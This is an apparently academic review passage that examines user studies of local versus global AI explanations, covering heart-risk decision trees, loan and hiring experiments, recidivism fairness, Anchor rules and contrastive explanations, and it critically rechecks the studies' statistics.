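In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) tested explanations of decision trees that classify a patient's risk of coronary heart disease as high or low. They analysed answers from 49 people, who were shown five patients, each with a different explanation.

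One explanation was a feature attribution, which scores how much each feature pushed the output up or down. Participants saw it as a ranked list of the features that counted towards the prediction. Two more explanations showed the patient's path through a tree, and the last two listed all the rules in a tree that lead to "high risk" and named the one that applied to the patient. The path and the rule list each had an easy version, from a tree with six leaves, and a hard version, from a tree with nine or ten.

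After reading, participants marked which of 11 features, such as age and smoking, had influenced the prediction. The correct answers were the features on the path if the explanation was a path, and all the features in the tree if it was a rule list. Participants also rated the explanations, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

| Explanation | "I understand how the model would treat another patient" | "Too long" | Errors out of 11 | Correct features missed |
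|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.66 | 0.16 | 1.4 | 19% |
| Path, easy | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.8 | 16% |
| Path, hard | 0.67 | 0.23 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Rule list, easy | 0.72 | 0.56 | 2.1 | 25% |
| Rule list, hard | 0.74 | 0.52 | 3.3 | 41% |

Ratings of understanding did not differ significantly between easy and hard versions, or between paths and rule lists. Errors rose significantly with difficulty for both, and were higher for rule lists, partly because a rule list has more features to remember (seven here, against four or five for a path). But readers of rule lists also missed a larger share of the features, as shown in the last column, which is calculated from the published error counts.

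The ratings for the paths look too high for a different reason. A path covers one patient and similar patients, but people who read one felt almost as able to predict the model's behaviour for another patient as people who read every high-risk rule.

Some of the errors come from the wording. The hard versions used "even if" for features that seemed to point the other way, and about half or more of the participants left such features out. In the paper's illustration, a Mr Bender is at high risk because of his weight and drinking, even if he is not a heavy smoker. Heavy smokers are at high risk in that tree anyway, so his smoking makes no difference to his result, just as Ana's clean payment record made none to hers. A reader who leaves smoking out is right under Ignatiev and colleagues' definition of a why-explanation, but the omission would have counted as an error in the study because smoking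 is on his path. For a rule list, leaving it out is a real error, since smoking decides the outcome for other patients.

Participants also confused the cholesterol measures. With the easy rule list, 37 of the 49 missed "HDL cholesterol", and some marked a different cholesterol feature instead.

Sivaprasad and colleagues sorted participants into three groups with a clustering algorithm. One group of 11 people preferred the paths, while the other two groups, 38 people in total, rated the rule lists as more understandable. All three groups made more errors with the rule lists, so most people preferred the kind of explanation they understood less well. The groups are weaker evidence that there are distinct types of reader, because the algorithm formed them partly from the same ratings.

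Each version also used a different tree and a single patient, so an unusually confusing tree could explain some of the differences. More than 80% of the participants were aged 30 or under, while the trees covered patients aged 60 and over.

### Conclusions that an explanation does not support

Suppose the bank tells Ana only that an income of €50,000 would have got her the loan. She might conclude that income is the most important factor in the tree. The bank's statement is true, but it doesn't support that conclusion.

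*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* measured how often people make this kind of mistake. Its 200 participants saw explanations of models that predict the risk of a chronic disease. About half saw a decision tree explained, and the rest a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. Everyone saw four kinds of explanation, each about a different disease so that they couldn't carry over what they had learned.

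For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them, so the correct answer for the other was "cannot infer".

| Explanation | Scope | Right about what it stated | Right about what it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of how the output changes when two of a person's features change | Local | 85% | about 24% |
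| Bar chart of each feature's overall importance | Global | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual explanation | Local | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself, as a tree or an equation | Global | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are estimates from the paper's regression results. Random guessing among the three answers would be correct 33% of the time. For three of the four explanations, people scored below that on questions the explanation left open, so they were drawing wrong conclusions rather than just guessing.

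People wrongly inferred from the global bar chart that raising a particular feature would raise a person's risk, although the chart showed only how much the model relied on the feature, not whether the feature raised or lowered that risk. They also wrongly inferred from the two-feature chart and the counterfactual explanation that the features mentioned were the most important. They tended to assume that the decision tree's first test was the most important, which can be wrong, as it would be for Ana.

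Participants understood what was stated in one local and one global explanation well, but did poorly with another of each, so scope doesn't account for the difference. Both of the well-understood explanations were charts, so presentation may have mattered more. Participants spent only about seven seconds longer on the global explanations than on the local ones, out of roughly three minutes for each.

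The researchers conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also easier to over-interpret. The table fits this conclusion, but it covers only four kinds of explanation, each tested with different questions, which may not have been equally hard. The pattern also doesn't appear across individual participants, as those who understood more of the information in the explanations were not significantly better or worse at recognising what could not be inferred from them.

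Some of the errors may come from habit, since questions in other surveys usually have an answer. "Cannot infer" was the right answer for four of the eight statements, but people chose it only 1.9 times on average. Habit doesn't seem to be the whole reason, though, because for the importance chart and the model itself, people who wrongly drew a conclusion were significantly more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't.

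### Believing that single cases have taught you the model

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether local explanations give people a false sense that they understand the whole model. Such a false sense is a form of the illusion of explanatory depth, which usually shrinks when people have to explain what they think they know.

Participants acted as private lenders. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with each borrower's risk of default, predicted by a vote of 100 decision trees. A cell was red if the borrower's value for that feature raised the risk above the average of 32%, and blue if it lowered it. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the risk by seven percentage points. Participants could also load new borrowers and test invented ones.

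Forty people took part by video call with a researcher, and 107 worked alone online. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the features and 7 meant also knowing how they interact.

| After this stage | On a call | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
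| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting the model's outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their own test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Both groups ended up rating their understanding significantly lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The drop was justified, since people on a call answered only 2.85 of the eight test questions correctly and people working alone only 2.66, compared with about 1.9 expected from guessing. Writing an explanation lowered the ratings only in the group on a call, who spent 11 minutes on it, compared with 7 for those working alone. Chromik and colleagues think writing an explanation helps only people willing to put in the effort.

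Six participants thought aloud while they worked, and their comments suggest how the false sense of understanding arises. They made rules from striking cases. One decided, for example, that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk. Such rules often missed another feature that also affected the risk. Some participants assumed that a feature must always push the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't. The rules and the assumption are reasonable guesses from a few cases, but they fail when features interact.

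The ratings also suggest that the explanations caused only a small part of the overconfidence. People working alone already rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanation, and the explanations raised this by 0.42. Their final rating was 0.69 below their initial one. No group received a global explanation, so the experiment can't show whether one would have produced a stronger or weaker illusion.

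### Unfairness in a single prediction

Local explanations may teach people little about a whole model but still draw attention to a problem in one case. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 online workers how fair they found predictions of whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The predictions came from a logistic regression trained on records from Broward County, Florida, which have a known racial bias. The model used five features: race, age, the seriousness of the charge, earlier convictions and juvenile convictions.

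Race had a small weight, 0.177, which counted against African American defendants. If a defendant's other features put the probability of reoffending at exactly 50%, adding this weight raises it to

1 / (1 + e^−0.177) = 54.4%

Race could therefore change the prediction only for people very close to the borderline. The researchers found 23 cases in which changing the defendant's race would have changed the prediction, and 992 in which it would not. As the calculation implies, the model's confidence in the 23 cases was never above 54%.

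Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation:

- **Weights (global):** plus and minus signs for how much each feature counts
- **Group figures (global):** the share of past defendants of each age, race and so on who had the predicted outcome
- **Changes (local):** the changes to this defendant's features that would reverse the prediction
- **Identical cases (local):** the share of past defendants with the same features who had the predicted outcome

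Participants judged the predictions for six defendants, including two for whom race decided the prediction. They rated those two predictions as less fair, and the gap was wider with local explanations, though the evidence for this difference is mixed. The list of changes widened the gap significantly more than the weights did (*p* = 0.02). It also widened the gap more than the group figures did, and identical cases widened it more than the weights did, but these two differences were only marginally significant (both *p* = 0.07).

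Scope is a plausible explanation, because a reader of the weights would have to add them up to find out whether race had changed the prediction for a particular defendant. But when race was decisive, the list of changes also showed explicitly that a defendant of the other race would have received the opposite prediction, which is almost a definition of discrimination. The identical cases were just as local but did not include this information.

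Whether people objected also depended on what they already believed. About a third considered race a fair or neutral factor in predicting crime, and the statement about race did not trouble them. Dodge and colleagues had to account for these views before they found a significant three-way pattern, in which the list of changes was most effective at exposing the problem in the biased model.

Global explanations, by contrast, made the predictions seem fairer to people who already trusted machine learning, which is no advantage if the model is biased. The race weight also affected every African American defendant's score, including the many whose prediction it didn't change. The study reports no clear advantage for global explanations in exposing this, although they are the obvious place to notice it.

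Participants tended to find explanations that cited identical past cases the least fair. One objected that a defendant had been compared with only 22 people, barely half of whom had reoffended. The objection has some merit, because in 16% of the test cases most of the identical past defendants had the opposite outcome to the one the model predicted, so the explanation contradicted the prediction.

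### When people are asked matters too

A medical diagnosis can change as new information arrives, so an explanation may have different effects early and late. Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, compared local and global explanations in a simulated re-diagnosis. Mueller and colleagues, summarizing Alam's earlier work, qualify the finding that local reasons raised immediate satisfaction while global explanations affected final judgments of understanding. They report that explanations influenced trust and satisfaction only at critical moments, when the system was making errors or the diagnosis was changing. Averages over a whole session could hide this effect.

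Neither half of that finding comes from a test of understanding. People rated how well they understood the system at the end, and in Chromik and colleagues' experiment, ratings of this kind fell once participants saw their test results. The global explanations may have taught people more, or may only have made them feel better informed.

### Pairing explanations to prevent misreadings

If each kind of explanation invites its own mistakes, a second explanation might correct them. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose choosing pairs of explanations for this purpose. Listing everything an explanation leaves out would be impractical, so they look for the wrong conclusion readers are most likely to draw and add an explanation that addresses it.

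One example is a person at risk of a heart attack. A feature attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most to the prediction, so the person may think that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual explanation corrects this by showing that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise would together change the prediction. On its own, the counterfactual might suggest that blood pressure and exercise matter most, which the attribution corrects.

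A good pair, on this account, has four properties. The second explanation adds something new, may offer a broader or more detailed view, doesn't repeat too much of the first, and shares enough with it for people to connect the two. Xuan and colleagues express the balance between novelty and overlap as

gain from *Y* = *H*(*Y*) − *I*(*X*; *Y*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the amount of intelligible information in the second explanation and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the amount it shares with the first. If the second contains five units of information and shares two, it adds three. The largest possible gain isn't the aim, because two explanations with nothing in common would be hard to combine.

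Designers can't yet use the formula to choose a pair, because the researchers list what *H* depends on, such as the number of features and the length of the explanation, but don't say how to calculate it. The amount of new information also doesn't show whether it is the right information, since three new units might not correct the reader's mistake.

Both explanations in the heart-attack example are local, so a pair need not combine a local explanation with a global one. The proposal's example of a pair that people would struggle to connect is a counterfactual explanation and global feature importance. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, which shares several authors with the proposal, had suggested this pair as a remedy. Dodge and colleagues also favour mixing scopes, with a global explanation for judging the model and local ones for checking individual cases.

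Nobody has yet tested the proposed pairs on users to see which view is right. Kulesza and colleagues found that people had better mental models when explanations were more complete, which gives some reason for optimism. But users of the paper recommender sometimes took longer when they had both local and global explanations, and a pair can correct a mistake only if people read both.

### When a global explanation is worth adding

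*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) tries to explain why studies disagree about global explanations. In some studies, these explanations helped people understand a model and avoid trusting it too much. In others, they added work without improving performance.

The survey attributes the difference to the task. Global explanations helped when people had to predict an uncertain future from tables of data, such as whether someone would reoffend. A table doesn't show how much each feature should count, so it is useful to know how the model weighs the features. Global explanations made no difference when people could check the AI's answer by reading a text. The X-ray study fits this account loosely, since the students could see the image and a general description of the network hardly helped.

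The account is plausible but is based on very few studies. Ziadeh and Knoche cite two in which global explanations only added work, and describe both as prediction tasks based on material such as text. But in their overview table, they classify one as based on numerical and categorical data, and the other as a diagnostic task rather than a prediction task.

They also suggest that experts in a field rely more on global explanations than on local ones. A doctor can often judge a case from the patient's data, so knowing how the model works in general is more useful. But the study they cite recruited online workers, so it is poor evidence about doctors.

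## Loan and hiring decisions: who gains from local explanations

Herm warned that easy explanations may encourage over-reliance, but did not test this. Federico Cau and Lucio Davide Spano deliberately included wrong predictions in two experiments, one on loans and one on hiring. They later combined the data to ask whether local explanations help people resist a wrong prediction, and whether this depends on the person.

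Need for cognition is the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. In a six-item questionnaire, people rate how well statements such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun" describe them. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier studies which found that people with high scores make better decisions with AI support and gain more from designs that make them think, such as showing an explanation without a recommendation. If global explanations take more effort, we might expect local ones to help mainly people with low scores.

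### Eight loan applications

In the loan experiment, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, 288 people approved or rejected applications described by 11 features. The AI was a vote of 100 decision trees that was right about 83% of the time on test data. Each participant had one of six kinds of help:

- no AI
- the AI's suggestion, its confidence in that suggestion and its 83% accuracy
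- the same, plus three similar applications
- the same, plus a bar chart of how much each feature counted for or against the suggestion
- the same, plus a rule that the application met
- the same, plus three counterfactual explanations, each an altered application that would have had the other output

Participants practised on eight applications with feedback, then decided eight more without it. They earned an extra 12 pence for each correct decision in the second set. After each of these decisions, they rated its difficulty from 1 ("very easy") to 7 ("very difficult"), and this single rating was the measure of cognitive load. Like Herm's question, the rating covers the whole task, not just the explanation.

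### Harder to understand but more useful

Participants found the counterfactual explanations significantly harder to understand than the bar charts (*p* = 0.015). Cau and Spano nevertheless conclude that these explanations raised accuracy overall and lowered load when the AI was right.

The overall gain in accuracy is uncertain. Its *p*-value was 0.0149, above the threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses. They also found no significant difference between any two of the six groups.

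A follow-up analysis separated the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong. Effects are given in log-odds, where 0 means no effect and 0.69 doubles the odds. Counterfactual explanations had an effect of 0.87 on accuracy, and this effect changed by −0.84 when the AI was right. Read in the usual way, these figures mean that the explanations more than doubled the odds of a correct decision when the AI was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right (0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03). But Cau and Spano's later paper describes the result as an improvement when the AI was correct.

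The reported figure for load, −0.48 points, is the difference between the explanations' effect when the AI was right and their effect when it was wrong. Explanations may have lowered load when the AI was right, raised it when the AI was wrong, or both. A rise when the AI was wrong would fit the gain in accuracy, since questioning a suggestion takes more work than accepting it.

The similar applications looked almost the same on screen as the counterfactual explanations, since both groups saw three applications with the differing values highlighted. The similar applications had no measurable effect on accuracy, reliance or load, so any benefit of the counterfactual explanations is more likely to come from their content than from their layout.

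One participant liked the counterfactual explanations for showing which features were more important. This is a misreading, and participants in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* often made it too.

### How confident the AI claimed to be

The AI's stated confidence had a clearer effect than any explanation. When confidence was high, people agreed with the AI more often and rated the decisions about 0.4 points easier. They also ranked the AI's information as more important to their decision than the explanation, but when confidence was low they ranked the two about equally.

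The table shows all eight applications. The percentages appear to cover the 240 participants who saw the AI's suggestions.

| Confidence | Suggestion | Was the AI right? | Participants who agreed | Average load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Approve | Yes | 90.4% | 3.1 |
| High | Reject | Yes | 85.4% | 3.3 |
| High | Approve | No | 85.4% | 3.3 |
| High | Reject | No | 72.9% | 3.4 |
| Low | Approve | Yes | 71.2% | 3.8 |
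| Low | Approve | Yes | 56.2% | 3.7 |
| Low | Reject | Yes | 44.2% | 3.8 |
| Low | Approve | No | 72.1% | 3.5 |

The AI was right less often when it was confident (two of four cases) than when it was unsure (three of four). Cau and Spano had chosen many applications that the AI got wrong, so its accuracy in the study was lower than the 83% participants had been told. Participants decided 52% of the cases correctly on average, but would have got 62.5% right by following every suggestion.

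People can agree with the AI without copying it. At low confidence, participants agreed least with the one suggestion to reject, which may mean that they preferred to approve loans. They saw the suggestion before deciding for themselves, so the experiment doesn't show what each of them would have decided without it.

### Local against "model-centric" explanations

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, combined part of the loan data with part of the hiring data, 242 people in total. They compared local explanations, which scored the features of one application, with "model-centric" explanations.

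They first looked at 1,066 decisions in which the AI was right. The odds of a correct decision were 1.46 times as high with local explanations as with model-centric ones (*p* = 0.030), and 2.83 times as high with high confidence as with low confidence (*p* < 0.001). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Converted to percentages, the regression coefficients give these shares of correct decisions:

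| Explanation | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model-centric | 49% | 73% |
| Local | 59% | 81% |

Local explanations added eight or nine percentage points, although the paper's text puts the gain at about 6%. High confidence added more than 20 points.

When the AI is right, people decide correctly by agreeing with it, so anything that makes them more willing to follow it will raise accuracy, even if it teaches them nothing about the application. The loan table shows this problem with confidence, which also went with high agreement when the AI was wrong. The cases where the AI is wrong show whether local explanations help people judge a suggestion or only persuade them to accept it.

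### What Anchor rules are

In the loan data, the "model-centric" explanations were the rules, which came from Anchors, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) designed to explain single predictions. Anchors searches for a short list of conditions that the case meets and that nearly always lead to the same output, whatever the other features are.

*MAnchors* (2025) defines the search by two quantities. A rule's precision is the share of the cases meeting it that get the same output as the case being explained. Its coverage is the share of all cases that meet it. For a case *x*, the method looks for

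the rule *r* with the largest coverage, such that *x* meets *r* and P(precision of *r* ≥ *τ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

where *τ* is the required precision, 95% in the loan experiment, and *δ* is a small allowed chance of error. The chance of error is there because the method estimates precision by trying out a sample of inputs on the model.

By contrast, the exact why-explanation for Ana's rejection, an income below €50,000 and a debt above €20,000, has a precision of 100%. Suppose 300 of the bank's 1,000 applicants earn less than €50,000. Of these, 250 owe more than €20,000 and are rejected. Another 38 owe less but are rejected because they have missed a payment. The remaining 12 are approved.

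| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Income below €50,000 and debt above €20,000 | 250 of 250 (100%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |
| Income below €50,000 | 288 of 300 (96%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |

Both rules reach 95%, and Anchors would return the second because it covers more people. Ana would get a shorter answer than the exact one, but it would leave out her debt, even though paying the debt down to €20,000 would have got her the loan.

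*Nothing Else Matters* (2016) describes an earlier version of the method, which already looked for the shortest rule with high precision and used the rule's length as a stand-in for the reader's effort.

### Why the comparison is not one of scope

An Anchor rule is a why-explanation that allows a small share of exceptions, which makes it local. A guide from the Alan Turing Institute lists the lack of insight into a model's overall behaviour as one of the method's limitations. But the rules are not purely local, because the search favours those that apply widely. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) describes this as keeping "some notion of globality". *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) found, on other data, that coverage can be relatively high for models like the one in the loan experiment.

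Ana's rule covers only 30% of the applicants, so it can't be used to predict the decisions for the rest. Carla, whom the tree approves, would get a different rule. A how-explanation would need enough rules to cover every applicant.

The loan data therefore compare two local explanations, which differ in several ways that could have affected people's decisions. The bar chart included features that counted against the AI's suggestion, while the rule listed only conditions that supported it. The rule also came with its precision and coverage, two measures that most participants had probably never seen before the study.

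The hiring data don't allow a clean comparison of local and global explanations either. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested four kinds of explanation. Two of them described the model but not its training data, and these were labelled "local" and "local/global". Cau and Spano's later paper calls the second kind global, but the original label suggests that it included local information as well. "Model-centric" apparently meant that an explanation was about the model rather than the training data, which is true of local explanations too.

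Participants in the hiring experiment also saw an explanation only if they requested one. Any who never did would have decided without one, whichever group they were in, which would make differences between the groups harder to detect. The original analysis found no significant difference in accuracy or over-reliance among the four kinds of explanation.

The advantage of feature scores over rules seems to contradict an earlier result from Ribeiro and colleagues, but the tasks were different. Their participants predicted a model's outputs for new cases more precisely and with less effort when they had Anchor rules than when they had linear explanations, which give each feature a weight. A rule states which new cases it applies to, and someone predicting the model's outputs needs to know that. Someone deciding on a loan has to judge whether the model is right, and a list of features for and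 against approval may help more with that.

### Copying an unsure AI

For their second question, Cau and Spano looked at decisions in which the AI was wrong and had low confidence. They report that local explanations made people with a low need for cognition less likely to copy the AI's answer and people with a high need for cognition more likely to. They suggest that concrete explanations keep less analytical people from copying blindly, while more analytical people study the explanation and convince themselves that the wrong answer is right.

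The percentages in the paper's text don't match its regression table. The table gives a starting value, or intercept, of 1.44 for people with a low need for cognition and a model-centric explanation. In a logistic regression this corresponds to a probability of

1 / (1 + e^−1.44) = 81%

The text gives 28% for the same group. The other three groups have the same problem:

| Need for cognition | Explanation | Copied the AI, according to the regression | Copied the AI, according to the text |
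|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Model-centric | 81% | 28% |
| Low | Local | 62% | 11% |
| High | Model-centric | 67% | 17% |
| High | Local | 80% | 24% |

Both versions show the same pattern, but in one most people copied the AI whatever explanation they had, and in the other few did. The higher figures are more plausible, at least for loans, because 72.1% of participants in the loan experiment agreed with the one suggestion that was both wrong and made with low confidence. The table labels its intercept "hiring", which implies that the model also had a term for the loan task, but the table doesn't list one. The missing term could explain a gap between the two tasks, but probably not a figure as low as 28% for loans.

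The evidence for the pattern itself is also thin. It comes from 133 decisions, and the difference between the two personality groups has a *p*-value of 0.041. The drop among people with a low need for cognition was not significant by itself (*p* = 0.10). The paper reports no separate test for the rise among the others, but its standard errors imply a *p*-value of about 0.2. So the data suggest that the two groups reacted differently, but do not establish that local explanations helped one or harmed the other. The size of the difference is also very uncertain, with an odds ratio of 5.16 and a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 25.

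Many of the 133 decisions may concern the same applicant. The loan experiment had only one case in which the AI was wrong and unsure, so each participant could contribute at most one decision. Cau and Spano say that 146 people came from the loan experiment and 96 from the hiring one, but these numbers look swapped. The loan experiment divided 288 people among six groups, so two groups together would have about 96 people. If the numbers are swapped, up to 96 of the 133 decisions were about one loan application, and something unusual about it could have produced the pattern.

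The paper is also unclear about how the researchers measured the trait in this analysis. The methods describe a split at the median, the results refer to a standardised score, and the regression table mentions "tails", which would mean leaving out people in the middle. These choices can change a result this close to the usual threshold of 0.05. Under the stricter threshold of 0.01 that the researchers used for the loan experiment, neither this result nor the advantage of local explanations when the AI was right would be significant.

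Neither original experiment found that need for cognition affected accuracy, and the loan experiment found no effect on cognitive load either. The later result could still hold, because opposite effects in different explanation groups could cancel out in an average. But the pattern appeared only after the researchers had narrowed the data to one kind of AI error. They left out errors the AI made with high confidence, although two of the three wrong suggestions in the loan experiment were of this kind and people agreed with them at least as often.

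Cau and Spano suggest that systems could emphasise local explanations for people with a low need for cognition, and withhold or reword them for people with a high need when the AI is unsure. A designer would need much stronger evidence before hiding explanations from anyone because of a personality score. Even if the regression is right, 62% of the people who supposedly benefited from local explanations still copied the wrong answer.

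## Exercise advice and two robots: contrastive answers against full ones

The why-not answers in the sensor experiments were no shorter than the why-answers, so the results don't show what people gain or lose when a contrastive answer leaves reasons out. Two recent experiments used shorter contrastive answers. In both, each explanation covered a single decision, and some participants got all the reasons for it while others got only the reasons that favoured it over a particular alternative.

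### Predicting what people would choose

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, asked people to choose exercises for invented characters and analysed answers from 628 participants. One character, Natalie, is a retired 62-year-old who isn't very active, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor and group activities. Participants chose from seven exercises, including swimming, boxing and pilates. The right answer was the one that best fitted the judgments of an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement.

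The AI system suggested pilates for Natalie. People given a one-sided explanation read that pilates suits her fitness, serves both of her goals and usually takes place indoors and in groups. People given a contrastive explanation read that many people would choose resistance training for her, and that it may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for her flexibility.

Four modules produce the contrastive explanation:

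1. The task model chooses an exercise, which is the fact.
2. The human model predicts what a layperson would choose, which is the foil.
3. The contrast module works out where the two exercises differ.
4. The presentation module, the language model GPT-4, turns the differences into sentences and adds everyday knowledge, such as that pilates lengthens the muscles.

The first two modules both score an exercise by measuring how well it fits the character's fitness, goals and preferences, multiplying each result by a weight, and adding everything up. They differ only in their weights. The researchers estimated the task model's weights from 322 comparisons by the expert, and the human model's from 100 choices by 20 laypeople.

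With invented scores under the expert's weights, Natalie's case could look like this:

| | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Muscle | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Flexibility | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Indoor and group setting | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | +2 |

The task model picks pilates. Suppose that laypeople give muscle twice as much weight as the expert does, and flexibility a third as much. Resistance training then wins by 6 points to 5, so it becomes the foil. The contrast module goes back to the expert's weights and uses the differences in the last column. It gives flexibility as the reason for pilates and muscle as the concession, and omits the rows with a difference of zero.

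The researchers wanted the foil to be a mistake, so when both models ranked the same exercise first, they used the human model's second choice. In a check with 50 new characters, the two models agreed on 60%. Participants may therefore often have read that "many people" would choose an exercise that the human model had ranked second.

### What people learned about exercise

Everyone did five tasks without help, then 14 with the help their group received, and then five more without help. The last five measured learning, and the researchers adjusted those scores for results on the first five. In the table, Cohen's *d* is the difference from the group without AI, in standard deviations.

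| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 0.30 |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 0.40 |
| Contrast with the participant's own first choice | 43% | 0.47 |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 47% | 0.65 |

People who saw contrasts with a predicted choice learned significantly more than people who saw one-sided explanations (*d* = 0.35, *p* = 0.02), a difference of 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. All three kinds of contrast also led to significantly more learning than no AI, while one-sided explanations did not. The comparisons with the group without AI are less reliable because the researchers excluded people who got fewer than 20% of the tasks right, but only from the groups with AI, which may have raised those groups' averages.

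Buçinca and colleagues think a contrast helps because it addresses a mistake the reader is likely to make. If so, readers should learn more from a predicted foil than from a random one. They did in this sample, but the evidence is weak (*d* = 0.26, *p* = 0.09 after correction for multiple tests). The researchers point out that even a random exercise from the list was fairly sensible, which would make the two groups more alike. A randomly chosen hospital treatment, by contrast, would usually be absurd.

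The results of the group that made its own choice first are harder to reconcile with this idea. Its members got a contrast with the exercise they had in mind, so they should have learned the most. But they scored four percentage points below the group with predicted foils, although that difference was not significant, and they did not learn significantly more than people with one-sided explanations (*d* = 0.16). This may be because they got a one-sided explanation whenever their choice matched the AI's. They also felt less competent than the other groups with AI, perhaps because they kept reading explanations of why they were wrong.

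The test measured knowledge of exercise, not of the AI system, but the two overlap more than usual here because the correct answers came from the same expert weights as the system's good suggestions. Someone who learned to choose well therefore also learned something about how the system chooses. The result doesn't contradict the sensor experiments, in which why-answers taught people more than why-not answers. Those participants had to work out the rules of an unfamiliar device, while people choosing exercises already had opinions that a contrastive answer could correct.

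Need for cognition made no significant difference to how much people learned from any of the explanations. Actively open-minded thinking, the tendency to weigh evidence against one's own beliefs, did seem to matter. People who scored high on it got 52% right after contrasts with predicted foils, compared with 42% for people who scored low. After one-sided explanations, the gap was only two points. The researchers tested the gap within each explanation group but not whether the gaps differed from each other, so these results don't yet show that contrasts suit open-minded people in particular.

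### Accuracy, wrong advice and effort

The extra learning came without a clear loss of accuracy. During the 14 assisted tasks, people got 56% right with predicted foils, 57% with their own choice as the foil and 58% with one-sided explanations, and these differences were not significant. Without AI, people got 31% right.

The researchers made the AI give wrong suggestions in four of the 14 tasks. On these tasks, people with AI chose correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. Contrastive explanations did not help people reject the wrong suggestions. People followed 58% of them with either a one-sided explanation or a predicted foil, and 54% with a random foil. The design made it hard for predicted foils to do better, because the foil was also wrong whenever the AI was, and the explanation gave participants reasons to prefer the AI's option.

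The only measure of effort was a statement at the end, "I found this task mentally demanding", which people rated from 1 to 5. The five groups' ratings did not differ significantly. The rating covered all 24 tasks, and ten of those were the same for everyone, so a small reduction in effort could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiment provides fairly good evidence that a well-chosen contrast can teach people more, but almost none that it takes less effort to understand.

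### One card, six reasons

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* measures how many fewer reasons a contrastive explanation gives than a full one. A BDI (belief, desire, intention) agent is a program that chooses its actions based on its beliefs, goals and preferences, and Michael Winikoff's method explains those actions in the same terms.

In his example, an agent wants coffee and has three ways to get it: use the kitchen, which requires a staff card (its own or a colleague's), use the machine in Ann's office if she is there, or buy better coffee at a shop. The agent picks up its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. If someone asks why it picked up its own card, the full answer has six reasons. The table shows which remain when the question includes a foil. Winikoff gives the first foil, and the second follows from his rules.

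| Reason | Why not a colleague's card? | Why not go to the shop? |
|---|---|---|
| It wants kitchen coffee | Left out | Kept |
| It has its own card | Kept | Kept |
| A staff card is available | Left out | Kept |
| Ann is not in her office | Left out | Kept |
| It prefers its own card to a colleague's | Kept | Kept |
| It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Left out | Kept |

The agent's plans form a tree. At the top it chooses between the kitchen, Ann's office and the shop, and further down between the two cards. Taking a colleague's card would also have led to the kitchen, so the reasons for going to the kitchen don't explain the choice of card, and the method drops them. Going to the shop would have required a different choice at the top, so all six reasons are relevant. A contrast shortens the explanation most when the foil is close to what the agent did.

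To measure more generally how much contrast shortens answers, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each. He compared the full answer for each action with the contrastive answer for every possible foil. Once the full answer had more than ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive answer stayed roughly the same however long the full answer became. Contrast therefore shortens answers more as the agent's plans become more complex. This is good evidence that contrast shortens answers, though the foil was always known in the simulation.

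### A pancake robot and a rescue drone

Winikoff then tested such answers on people. He received 161 responses and analysed 104, excluding those from people who failed attention checks or rated trust inconsistently. Participants read three scenes about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone helping with search and rescue. One group got full explanations, one got contrastive explanations, and one got none.

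In one scene, the robot mixes the ingredients by hand. Its full explanation is that it wants to make pancake mix, wants to make pancakes and has no mixer. The contrastive explanation is only that it has no mixer.

After each set of three scenes, participants rated their trust in the system on a five-point scale. The table gives the medians.

| | Contrastive | None | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 |
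| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 |

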